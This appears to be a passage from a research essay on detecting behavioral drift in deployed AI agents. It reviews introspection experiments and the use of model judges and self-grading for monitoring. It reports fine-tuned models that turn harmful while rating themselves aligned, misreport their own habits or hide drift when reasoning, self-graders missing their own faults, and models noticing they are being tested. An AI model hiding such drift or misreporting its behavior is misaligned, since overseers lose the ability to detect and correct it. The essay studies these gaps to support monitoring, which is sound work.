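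## Whether a model can notice that it has changed

An engineer can compare the bug-fixing agent's March and June logs, but the agent can't make the same comparison with itself. Fine-tuning overwrites a model's weights, and the new weights contain no copy of the old ones, so the June agent can't run its March version to see what that version would have done. To notice its own drift, it would have to know its present habit and its former one, and compare the two.

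People at least have memories, but the essay writers in Nisbett and Wilson's review reported no change even though their opinions had just shifted. An agent might describe its change correctly from its notes or an old log, but so could anyone else who read them.

The question of whether a model knows it has changed can be about any of three abilities: reporting its present tendencies ("How often do you run the tests?"), detecting a disturbance ("Is anything interfering with your processing right now?"), and describing how its behavior differs from before ("What do you do differently now than in March?"). Detecting a disturbance requires some internal standard of what is normal, but no memory of an earlier version. Retraining may change that standard along with the behavior, and the new behavior would then seem normal to the model.

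An outside observer can detect the change by asking the old and new versions the same question in fresh sessions and comparing the answers, so the model doesn't have to report the change itself. This requires either saved answers from the old version or an old version that still runs, and it works only if the answers change when the behavior does. The bug-fixing agent answered in both March and June that it always runs the tests, so comparing its answers would show no drift.

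### Self-descriptions that move with training

A model's description of itself sometimes changes when fine-tuning changes its behavior. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior, such as choosing risky bets, without training them to describe it. The models could then describe the behavior when asked. The researchers also tried this with insecure code and with a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get the other player to say a secret word.

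In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the three settings on open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. They asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted the share of answers that matched the training. With extensive fine-tuning, the share was 100% for risky bets, 82% for insecure code, and 72% and 68% for two secret words in the game.

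They then replaced the fine-tuning with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations (the values it computes as it processes text). One vector per behavior produced most of the same self-descriptions. But a vector from the risky-bet training produced fitting answers about insecure code only 18% to 22% of the time, and vectors from the code training did no better on questions about risk. The models had apparently learned separate facts about themselves, without any general ability to monitor their habits.

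One simple possibility is that training pushes a model toward everything it associates with risk, so that it picks the gamble and also picks the word "risk" when offered "risk or safety". Its answer would be correct and would change with its behavior, even though it had never examined its choices. If so, asking the model should work best for habits that have a common name, and less well for changes that don't, such as running the tests in 62% of sessions instead of 92%.

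In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made the models broadly harmful. They then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, the models rated themselves on six pairs of traits, such as honest or dishonest. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is worst, the average self-rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the first round of fine-tuning and fell to 0.19 after the second.

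The researchers measured actual harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts. They generated ten replies to each and kept the score of the worst one, as graded by the original GPT-4.1. The original models averaged 0.07. The later averages, across the three sizes, were:

| Models | Harmfulness of replies | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then retrained on correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
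| Trained on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then retrained on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Self-ratings moved in the right direction every time. But after the repair, the trivia models rated themselves as less harmful than the code models did, even though the trivia models' replies were considerably more harmful. An engineer relying on the ratings would have concluded that the trivia models were nearly back to normal. Vaugrante and colleagues saw this gap in the smaller models. The full-size trivia model had recovered much further, to a harmfulness of 0.18.

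Across the 15 model versions, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79, far above the near-zero correlations in Blandfort and Pawar's tests. But this test was easier than predicting how one ordinary model's behavior varies between situations, because the 15 versions include untouched, deliberately damaged and partly repaired models. Self-ratings that only separated these groups could still produce a high correlation.

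The trivia models also rated themselves as much more harmful when they had to choose between two words than when they had to give a number, so a company comparing two versions would have to use the same wording and format for both. The researchers asked each version to describe its present self, then compared the answers themselves rather than asking the models whether they had changed.

In a later experiment, reported in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and reported that they were misaligned, but others gave harmful answers while still identifying themselves as aligned AI systems. An unchanged self-description therefore doesn't rule out even severe drift.

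A smaller experiment tested whether self-descriptions shift in proportion to the dose of bad data. It used versions of Llama 3 8B whose training data contained 0%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% insecure code, and counted certain kinds of words in their answers to questions such as "What kind of AI are you?" An index of confident-sounding language rose from 0 to 0.54 at the highest dose, but it also rose to 0.19 in a model trained only on secure code. The harmfulness of the models' output didn't follow the dose. On a 100-point scale, it was 78.4, 74.4, 65.4 and 84.5 at the four nonzero doses, compared with 72.8 for the secure-code model. Because harmfulness didn't build up steadily, the self-descriptions could hardly give early warning of it. The experiment used only one small model and four test questions, so whether self-descriptions could give early warning in other settings remains open.

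### What counts as introspection

A model's self-description can change along with its behavior because training changed each separately. To rule this out, researchers need exact criteria for introspection and a way to check whether a model meets them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) sets out four. Suppose the June agent says it runs the tests in about 62% of sessions.

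The first two criteria, accuracy and grounding, make up the definition of introspection given earlier. The answer must be right, and if the agent were still running the tests 92% of the time, it would have to say 92%. Internality excludes an agent that worked out the figure by reading its own earlier messages. The last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to have represented the fact about its own state internally before stating it.

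To explain this last requirement, Lindsey imagines researchers stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love", and then asking what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of that tendency. The sentence would be accurate and its cause would be internal, but the model would not have recognized anything about itself before it said the word. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence for this criterion.

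*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) proposes two conditions for introspection. Privileged access means that a model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. Second-order computation means that the model must represent something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess". Binder and colleagues' self-predicting models may meet the first condition but not the second, because a model could predict its answer just by simulating it.

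Drift monitoring doesn't need to meet every criterion for introspection. Singh and colleagues describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal value passes a threshold. They wouldn't call this introspection, but it would be useful to an operator if it worked. The most important criterion for an operator is grounding, because an answer that stays the same when the behavior changes can't reveal drift. The other criteria still help in judging whether a method that succeeded in an experiment would also work on a new kind of change.

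### Injecting a concept and asking about it

To test for grounding, researchers have to change an internal state and see whether the report changes with it. Lindsey did this with Claude models. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the model's activations as it processed "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a vector that roughly represents the concept. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the vector, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

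Claude Opus 4.1 reported and correctly named an injected thought in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer (one of the successive stages of computation in the network). It had to report the thought before naming it, because a model that has already written about bread could infer the injection from its own text. The released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

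The vectors might have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, so Lindsey also injected them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The model didn't say "yes" more often. However, some versions trained to avoid refusals often reported a vector when none had been injected, and models without training as assistants did no better than chance overall. A change in training can therefore affect how readily a model reports a disturbance.

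A 20% success rate would be useful if engineers could ask repeatedly. If real changes were as easy to detect as the best injections, and each attempt were independent, eight questions would give an 83% chance of at least one detection. But although the model gave no false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, eight questions would produce at least one false alarm about one time in five. The attempts also probably aren't independent, since the model detected some concepts more easily than others.

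The success rate also depended on whether the model was told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Claude Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that the model had recognized the injected concept. An engineer checking for unknown drift has to ask a similarly general question, because nobody knows in advance what to mention.

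Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent answers, and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. In trials without an injection, Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 trials and Llama gave none in 50. But neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of answers at any layer.

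The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones often came much later. When the researchers stopped the injection just before the model began to answer, the model still detected injections about as often but named the right concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and that the continuing injection later causes some replies to include the right word. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports this by tracing detection and identification to separate mechanisms in different layers.

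If a similar mechanism responded to drift, it would alert engineers that something was wrong, but they would have to check the logs to find out whether the agent had stopped running tests or started deleting files. The model's own explanation could mislead them, as "apple" would have.

Even a model's ability to detect an injection is less reliable than the zero false-alarm rates suggest. At many layers, injected models said "yes" just as often when asked whether another model had received an injection. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where the answers differed. At one of the best settings, Qwen still said in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than either, so it probably does detect some of them, but counting every "yes" as a detection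 would overstate how many.

### Telling an injection from a strange prompt

Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could tell the two apart by noticing that something was odd, without knowing that anyone had altered its activations. They added a third kind of trial with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

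Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on normal and injected trials, but both also often reported an injection when only the prompt was strange. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance, and most of Qwen's answers were that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result but failed when given three options.

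A deployed agent constantly receives unusual input, such as pasted error messages or memory notes that stress speed. If it reported a disturbance each time, its reports would vary with the customers' work. An operator might still want to know that a memory note was distorting the agent's behavior, but couldn't tell from the report whether the note or a new set of weights was responsible.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models seemed to detect their own internal conflicts. In one, a model knew a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but read a text claiming that the capital was Rome. It then had to sort the case into one of three groups by how strongly one of the competing beliefs registered in its activations. For one of the beliefs, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time. A simple classifier that saw only the model's initial encoding of "France" and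 "Rome" was right 50% of the time. The model may also have been judging from the words, so its success was not evidence of privileged access to its internal states.

Applying these results to drift raises a further difficulty. Lindsey suggests that the models may detect activations that deviate from what they expect in a given context. Those expectations presumably come from the model's weights. An injection changes the activations but not the weights, so the model still has its original expectations to compare them with. Retraining changes the weights, and probably the expectations too. A model might still detect a very light fine-tune, since Bozoukov and colleagues found that a single steering vector could imitate one. Researchers could test this by lightly fine-tuning a model and then asking it Lindsey's question.

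### Signals that don't reach the answer

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models, with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, whether anything had changed in their computation. Each altered run had a matching sham run, with the same question but no alteration. The score was the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC:

AUROC = P(g_altered > g_sham) + ½ P(g_altered = g_sham)

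Here g measures how strongly an answer indicates a change, and P is the probability over pairs of altered and sham runs. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A model that always gives the same answer also scores 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

Over 11,216 pairs, the models scored 0.5007. Ferrara's statistical test puts any real advantage over guessing below 0.0015, which is strong evidence that the models couldn't report these alterations, not just a failure to find an effect. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer on every trial that could be scored, but its stated confidence was lower after an alteration. That confidence alone separated altered runs from sham runs with a score of 0.647.

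The models' activations contained much more information about whether a run had been altered than their answers did. Ferrara trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations directly, to tell altered runs from sham runs. It was right 95.8% of the time in one model and 75.0% in another. A model fine-tuned to report such alterations classified all 100 altered and all 100 sham runs correctly. So ordinary training hadn't taught the models to report information that was available in their activations.

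Other experiments with open models found better reporting. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a model saw ten labelled words and had to say which one the researchers had altered internally, or answer "none". Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right word in 44% to 66% of altered trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. Model size therefore can't explain Ferrara's result. But Zou and colleagues had chosen the best layer and strength of alteration for each model, and kept only the 300 concepts that the model located most accurately.

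False alarms were also common, and they depended on details of the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B reported an alteration in 30% of unaltered trials when the ten words were labeled with the digits 0 to 9 in order, and in 87% when the same digits were in random order. A company that used such a question to detect drift could set off a false alarm by changing the layout of the prompt.

Zou and colleagues also found part of the path from signal to answer. Some attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, influenced whether the model reported any change, and others helped select which word it named. When they reset the first group to its values from an unaltered run, the model tended to answer "none", even though the second group still carried the location. A model can therefore contain information about a disturbance and still report no change, without intending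 to conceal it.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tracked this gap through the training of OLMo 3 32B, whose developers publish versions from every stage. The model read nine sentences and had to identify the one whose internal representation the researchers had altered. Early in training, a probe found the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered correctly 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. In the finished base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%.

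The finished model's success rate fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers moved the injection from the first layer to a slightly later one. Ferrara's near-perfect null result may therefore not hold for every kind of alteration. But software updates aren't designed to be easy for the model to notice, so engineers shouldn't expect success rates as high as those in experiments that chose the most favorable settings.

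Rubin and colleagues found that a probe could identify the altered sentence 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights. A disturbance leaves traces because of how the network passes information along, so finding one is little evidence of self-knowledge. Monitoring with a probe also requires access to the activations, which customers of a closed model don't have, and labelled examples of the change it should detect.

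All these alterations were artificial. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) looked for a similar gap in ordinary conversations, where activations change without any injection. They trained probes for four states, which they called wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, and tracked those states through 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models. At every turn, they also asked the model to rate the same state from 0 to 9 in a separate copy of the conversation.

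On average, the probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell over the ten turns, while the models' self-ratings rose. If the probes measure what their names suggest, anyone who relied on the self-ratings would have got the direction of the drift wrong. Martorell and Bianchi checked this assumption by pushing the models' activations along each probe's direction, and an outside judge could usually tell from the replies which way they had pushed.

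Asking the model for a rating moved the probe score by about three standard deviations, and the rating matched the model's state after the question much better than its state before. A question about the length of the last reply moved the score just as much. An engineer who interrupts an agent to ask about its state may therefore get an answer about the state the interruption produced.

### When behavior changes before the report does

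A model can also learn a new behavior well before it can describe it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden preferences, such as how much the noise or price of a washing machine mattered. During training, the model saw only which option each character chose. In separate conversations, the researchers inferred the model's preferences from its choices and asked it to state them as numbers.

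After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices followed the hidden preferences closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but the correlation between its stated preferences and its choices was only 0.25. By step 3,000, the first correlation had risen slightly to 0.92, while the second had jumped to 0.83 without any training in self-description. If a company had released the model at step 1,000, the model's behavior would have drifted almost completely, but its self-reports would not have reflected most of the change.

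Smaller Qwen models learned the choices about equally well but never learned to report them. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions, stated preferences were even negatively correlated with choices. Where the new information is stored seems to matter. When Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, it reported its preferences much more accurately than when they trained the later layers too. They suggest that information has to be stored early enough in the network for the parts that produce self-descriptions to use it.

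This led them to look for an internal sign that a report can be trusted. They estimated how much each trained component contributed to the model's choices and to its self-report, then measured how similar the two patterns were. If the report comes from the same source as the behavior, the patterns should overlap. Across 32 pairs of models trained on the same characters, the similarity averaged 0.34 for models with accurate self-reports and 0.08 for those with inaccurate ones.

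The measure doesn't require anyone to know whether the report is true, which would help with behavior that is too rare to count. But the researchers had selected models at the extremes, with correlations between statements and choices above 0.9 or below 0.3. All the models had also learned the same narrow kind of task. An ordinary update might leave a model between those extremes. The method also requires the model's weights, so only the developer of a closed model could use it.

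### Stating what changed

Most of these experiments ask a model about its current state. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, studied the harder task of stating how a fine-tuned model differs from the original. They gave each test model a hidden habit, such as bringing up basketball whenever a message began with a certain code. Then they left out the code and asked the model what topic it had been trained on. Another model turned the reply into a guess, and a judge scored the guess on a five-point scale. The average score was 1.21. Asking 20 ordinary questions and looking for clues in the replies raised the average only to 1.38.

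The researchers then trained an adapter, a small add-on to the weights, on 4,660 fine-tuned versions of the same original model, each labelled with its hidden topic. When they attached the adapter to 100 new versions and asked the same question, the average score was 4.76. It stayed above 4.5 when the habit had a kind of trigger that was not in the adapter's training data.

The adapter's training examples all started from the same original model, so it could learn which differences from that original went with which topics. An ordinary retrained model has no such reference point. Goel and colleagues also trained a second adapter to summarize news stories that a model had learned, and found that each adapter was essentially useless for the other's task. A company would therefore need thousands of labelled examples of the kind of change it wanted to detect, and unexpected drift is by definition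 a kind that nobody has labelled.

The company would also need the original model to build those examples. If it still has that model, it can give the old and new versions the same bugs to fix and count how often each one runs the tests.

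## Models as judges of logged behavior

A rule can find a test command in a log, but it can't determine whether the tests covered the code that changed, or whether the agent's closing message misled the user. Those questions require reading the transcript, and a company with thousands of sessions a month will usually have a model do it. The measured rate of a behavior then depends on the judge's mistakes as well as the agent's behavior, so a change in the judge's mistakes can look like drift in the agent.

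### From transcripts to a rate

The judge receives one transcript at a time, along with a prompt that defines the possible labels, and returns a label. A program then counts the sessions labelled bad and divides by the total number of sessions to get the observed rate.

Two numbers describe the judge's mistakes: s is the share of bad sessions it catches, and f is its false-alarm rate, the share of good sessions it wrongly labels bad. If the true rate of bad sessions is p, the judge correctly flags a share sp of all sessions and wrongly flags a share f(1 − p), so

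observed rate = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same formula to work out what a judge should report for a model that only just meets a safety limit. For drift, the useful step is to subtract one period from another. If s and f stay the same while the true rate goes from p₁ to p₂, then

change in observed rate = (s − f)(p₂ − p₁)

Suppose s is 80% and f is 2%. If the true rate rises from 5% to 10%, the observed rate rises from 5.9% to 9.8%, which is 3.9 points instead of 5. A fixed judge therefore understates changes in the true rate, but if the true rate stays constant, the observed rate varies only through sampling noise. If s equals f, the judge flags good and bad sessions equally often, so the observed rate doesn't depend on the agent's behavior.

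The judge in the bug-fixing example behaved this way. It labelled 10% of the March sessions and 34% of the June sessions as unverified, while the counted share of sessions without a test run rose from 8% to 38%. If the count is correct, the judge catches about 84% of the sessions without a test run and wrongly flags about 4% of the others. These errors shrink the measured rise from 30 points to 24.

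A smaller apparent change takes more data to detect. For the rise from 5% to 10%, the company would need about 740 sessions per period instead of 430. False alarms distort the results much more when the behavior is rare. With the same judge, a true rise from 0.4% to 0.9% appears as a rise from 2.3% to 2.7%. In the first period, about six out of seven flagged sessions are false alarms. The sample needed from each version increases from 4,000 to about 25,000.

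### When the model grades itself

In self-grading, an update can change p, s and f all at once. Suppose an update doubles the share of sessions in which the agent skips a necessary check, and also makes it half as likely to notice the omission when it reads its own transcripts:

| | Before the update | After, with a fixed judge | After, with self-grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate (p) | 5% | 10% | 10% |
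| Bad sessions caught (s) | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| False alarms (f) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Observed rate | 5.9% | 9.8% | 5.8% |

The fault has become twice as common, but the self-graded rate has fallen slightly. Collecting more sessions would make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. The opposite error can happen just as easily. If the true rate stays at 5% but the updated model gives false alarms in 6% of good sessions instead of 2%, the observed rate rises to 9.7%, almost the same as the rate a fixed judge would produce if the fault had doubled.

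Researchers have studied how models grade their own work mainly by comparing it with work by others. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), an early paper, defined self-preference as a model's tendency to favor its own outputs over texts by other models and people. It distinguished this from self-recognition, a model's ability to identify its own texts, because a model could prefer its own writing without recognizing it.

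A model might also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated this from bias and found that much of the self-preference in capable models was justified. Models still favored some of their own worse answers, especially on tasks they performed poorly on themselves. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but favored the wrong answers they did give more strongly. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the bias.

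This suggests that in self-grading, s is lowest on the sessions where the agent went wrong, which are the ones that matter most. It doesn't show that s falls after an update, because the experiments compared different models, not successive versions of one. But a company that relies on self-grading assumes that s stays the same, and has no measurement to support that.

Choosing another model from the same maker may not remove the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favored models that behaved like them, and models from their own family even when grading against a written rubric. A constant preference affects both periods alike, but an update could change the preference by making the agent more or less like its judge. If the company froze its March agent and used it to grade the June agent, the June work could get lower grades partly because it was less familiar.

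### When the company upgrades the judge

A company that uses a fixed judge eventually replaces it, because the judge becomes outdated or its provider withdraws it. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured how such a replacement changes the scores. They had the old and new versions of three open models score 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. Both versions scored the same proposals with the same prompt, so any difference came from the judge.

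In a test of the common assumption that newer judges are stricter, Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment could convert its scores into Gemma 3's. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments on each one and listed more defects in flawed proposals than in clean ones. A drift monitor using that score would have reported near-perfect stability, because s and f would have been almost equal.

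In another test, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on a small set of proposals and 0.73 on a larger one. A company that switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 during a monitoring period would see its agent's scores fall on the day of the switch, even if the agent had not changed.

Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge with about 200 calls on proposals whose quality is already known. If the new judge no longer separates good proposals from bad, the company shouldn't use it. If it ranks the proposals differently from the old judge, by more than two runs of the same version differ, the company should rescore the old material or keep the old judge. If only the average score has changed, recalibration may be enough. For drift monitoring, rescoring is the safest choice in either case, because a single fixed judge then scores the transcripts from both periods, but the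 company must have kept the old transcripts.

A judge reached through an API can also change without the company's knowledge. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes detecting this with anchors, which are items that people labelled before monitoring began. The current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor every few items. The anchors and their human labels stay fixed, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones changes, the judge must have changed.

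Li tested this on simulated streams of assistant replies, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through. The switch changed average scores by no more than 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the switch in all 60 streams with 200 anchors and a check after every fifth item, but in only 4 of 60 with 50 anchors and a check after every twentieth.

A stricter judge is a harder test for the method because it lowers scores just as a worse product would. When Li gave the judge a harsher prompt, the main monitor often raised an alarm too. The method then waited up to 300 items for the anchors to raise one as well, and it correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 streams. A simpler method, repeating an ordinary z-test at every new observation, raised an alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

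### Kaplan's instrument

Kaplan's October 2026 paper checks a judge-based measure the way a laboratory checks a scale: whether it gives the same reading twice, whether it responds to a known weight, and how small a difference it can detect.

The known weights were doses of harmful training data. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. Each training set contained the same 6,000 medical questions. At a dose of 75%, three-quarters of the answers were subtly harmful and the rest were correct. Kaplan compared the results with those of a model trained only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself.

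Kaplan then asked both models in each pair the same questions, none of which were about medicine. Thirty tested self-interest, meaning whether the model turned down resources or powers that its task didn't require. Thirty tested whether it accepted being stopped or modified, and 35 were plainly harmful requests. Each question in the first two groups came in six paraphrases. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, sorted the replies into a few categories, one of which counted as aligned. Drift was the difference, in percentage points, between the two models' shares of aligned replies.

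To check the judge, two reviewers labelled a sample of 60 replies without seeing the judge's labels. The judge agreed with them on 96% of the replies that took a clear position. This is limited evidence of its reliability, because one reviewer was an AI assistant and the human reviewer labelled only 20 replies.

For the null test, every model answered all the questions twice. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points, in either direction. Across 40 such comparisons, the 95% interval excluded zero twice, about as often as expected by chance. A reported drift of 2 or 3 points on 30 questions would therefore be weak evidence of a real change by itself.

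In the self-interest comparisons, most of this noise came from the models' own randomness, which accounted for 73% to 96% of the variability. The judge's inconsistency accounted for 2% to 16%, and the rest reflected real differences between models that varied from question to question. When the judge relabelled 600 replies, it gave the same label to 98.5% of them. Kaplan concludes that more questions would improve precision more than a better judge would. Extra paraphrases help less than extra questions because replies to paraphrases of the same question cluster together, which multiplied the variance by up to three.

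The smallest drift the test could detect depended on how varied a model's answers were. Qwen with reasoning on gave aligned answers to about 95% of the self-interest questions, and the test could detect a change of about 3 points. With reasoning off, or with Llama, the smallest change it could detect was 6.5 to 11 points, and detecting a 5-point change would take 50 to 140 questions. For the harmful requests, which had no paraphrases, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points.

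### Drift that disappeared when the model reasoned

The table gives the change in the aligned share on the self-interest questions, in percentage points, compared with the model trained on correct answers.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
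| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

When 75% of the training data was harmful, the same weights drifted by about 1 point with reasoning on and 30 points with it off. A shortage of data doesn't explain the small drift with reasoning on. Kaplan calculated that any such drift was probably within 3 points of zero, although differences between servers could add another 3. On medical questions held back from training, the judge labelled 2% of the model's answers harmful with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

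The judge made no mistake here, because the replies it read were acceptable. But the model's internal activations had changed. A reading associated with power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its level in the fully harmful model, as had the model's behavior with reasoning off. However, training on correct advice had already moved that reading about twice as far as training on the harmful answers then did, so the reading was better for detecting that a model had changed than for telling whether the change was harmful.

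Just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift, cutting it from 21 points to 5 in a separate run at the 75% dose, although the model had usually not finished thinking by then. Meaningless filler of the same length, such as repeated dots, seemed to hide some of it too, though this result was less certain. Kaplan found misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases, so the model apparently wasn't planning something harmful and then writing an innocent answer. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning gives the model's earlier safety training a chance to take effect. The experiments don't settle which is right, or whether larger models behave the same way.

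The result means that when a company monitors a model, each measurement applies only to the settings used. If a company shortens its agent's reasoning to save time, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in March, it could expose a change that had been in the weights for months. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

An overall score could also have hidden the drift. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behavior, training on harmful answers lowered the combined aligned share by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But self-interest alone worsened by about 18 points.

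### A finer scale and two counts

A yes-or-no label can miss replies that have become slightly worse but are still acceptable, so Kaplan had a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, grade the stored replies from 1 to 7. Its grades largely matched the first judge's labels, but they didn't reveal the hidden drift. At the 75% dose, the average grade on self-interest fell by 0.02 with reasoning on and by 1.74 with it off. Of the replies from the model trained on correct answers, 97% already scored 7, so the scale had hit a ceiling. Harder questions, rather than a finer scale, would have left room to measure a difference.

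One useful measure needed no judge. Qwen could write up to 8,000 tokens per reply, including its reasoning, and Kaplan counted how often it reached that limit without answering. The original model almost never did. After training on correct advice, the model reached the limit at least once on 30% of the questions, and after training on harmful advice, on 40%. The other medical versions reached it about as often. This count would have shown that the 75% model had changed, even with reasoning on, when the judge's results looked normal. But it would also have flagged the harmless version.

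The count also revealed an effect that no judge detected. Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the original model's prompt, written as if the model had given the answers itself. The model's self-interest score stayed within 1 point of its score with correct examples, but the model left 55 of 790 questions unanswered, compared with none when the examples were correct.

A second count, of how often the models mentioned being tested, went less well. Kaplan made it because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. The planned word list was too broad and included cases where the model was "evaluating" its options. With a narrower list, Kaplan found mentions of testing on 11% to 15% of questions for the original and the medically trained models, and on 75% with the 100 harmful examples in the prompt. These figures are only exploratory because Kaplan chose the narrower list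 after looking at the same data.

### Whether a fixed judge's biases cancel

Kaplan argues that a judge doesn't have to be more capable than the model it rates. If the judge's biases and blind spots stay the same, they cancel out in a comparison of its ratings from before and after a change in the model. The exception is a change that falls entirely within a blind spot, which the judge would miss.

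The formula supports only part of this. If false alarms add a constant number of points, these cancel in the subtraction, but missed cases still shrink the measured change by the factor s − f. In Kaplan's medical results, the judge was tested on answers already known to be harmful or correct, and it caught 77% of the harmful ones with no false alarms. With reasoning off, it labelled 54% of the fully harmful model's answers as harmful. If it caught the same share of harmful answers here, the true figure was about 70%, so the measured drift was 16 points too small. Kaplan acknowledges that the reported rates are too low.

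The claim also depends on s and f staying the same, and a frozen judge doesn't guarantee that. Its error rates depend on what it reads, and drift changes what it reads. If the rates are s₁ and f₁ in the first period and s₂ and f₂ in the second, then

change in observed rate = (s₁ − f₁)(p₂ − p₁) + (s₂ − s₁)p₂ + (f₂ − f₁)(1 − p₂)

The first term is the real change, reduced as before. The other two are errors that look like drift. When bad sessions are rare, the last term is the most dangerous because 1 − p₂ is close to 1. If a new writing style raises the false-alarm rate by 3 points, the observed rate rises by almost 3 points even if the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

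In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of how verbose a reply was correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. An update that only made replies longer could therefore change a model judge's ratings much more than a person's. The judges' ratings also matched the models' descriptions of themselves in a way that human ratings of the same replies did not. A model judge's agreement with an agent's self-report therefore isn't independent evidence that the report is true.

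*PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for when a fixed judge comes to agree less with people as users, policies or the mix of cases change. Li's anchors wouldn't reveal this, because they are old cases on which the judge performs as well as before.

Kaplan cites the null test as direct evidence that errors cancel, but the test can't show what happens when the replies change. Both samples come from the same model, so the judge reads the same kinds of replies twice and makes the same mistakes at the same rate.

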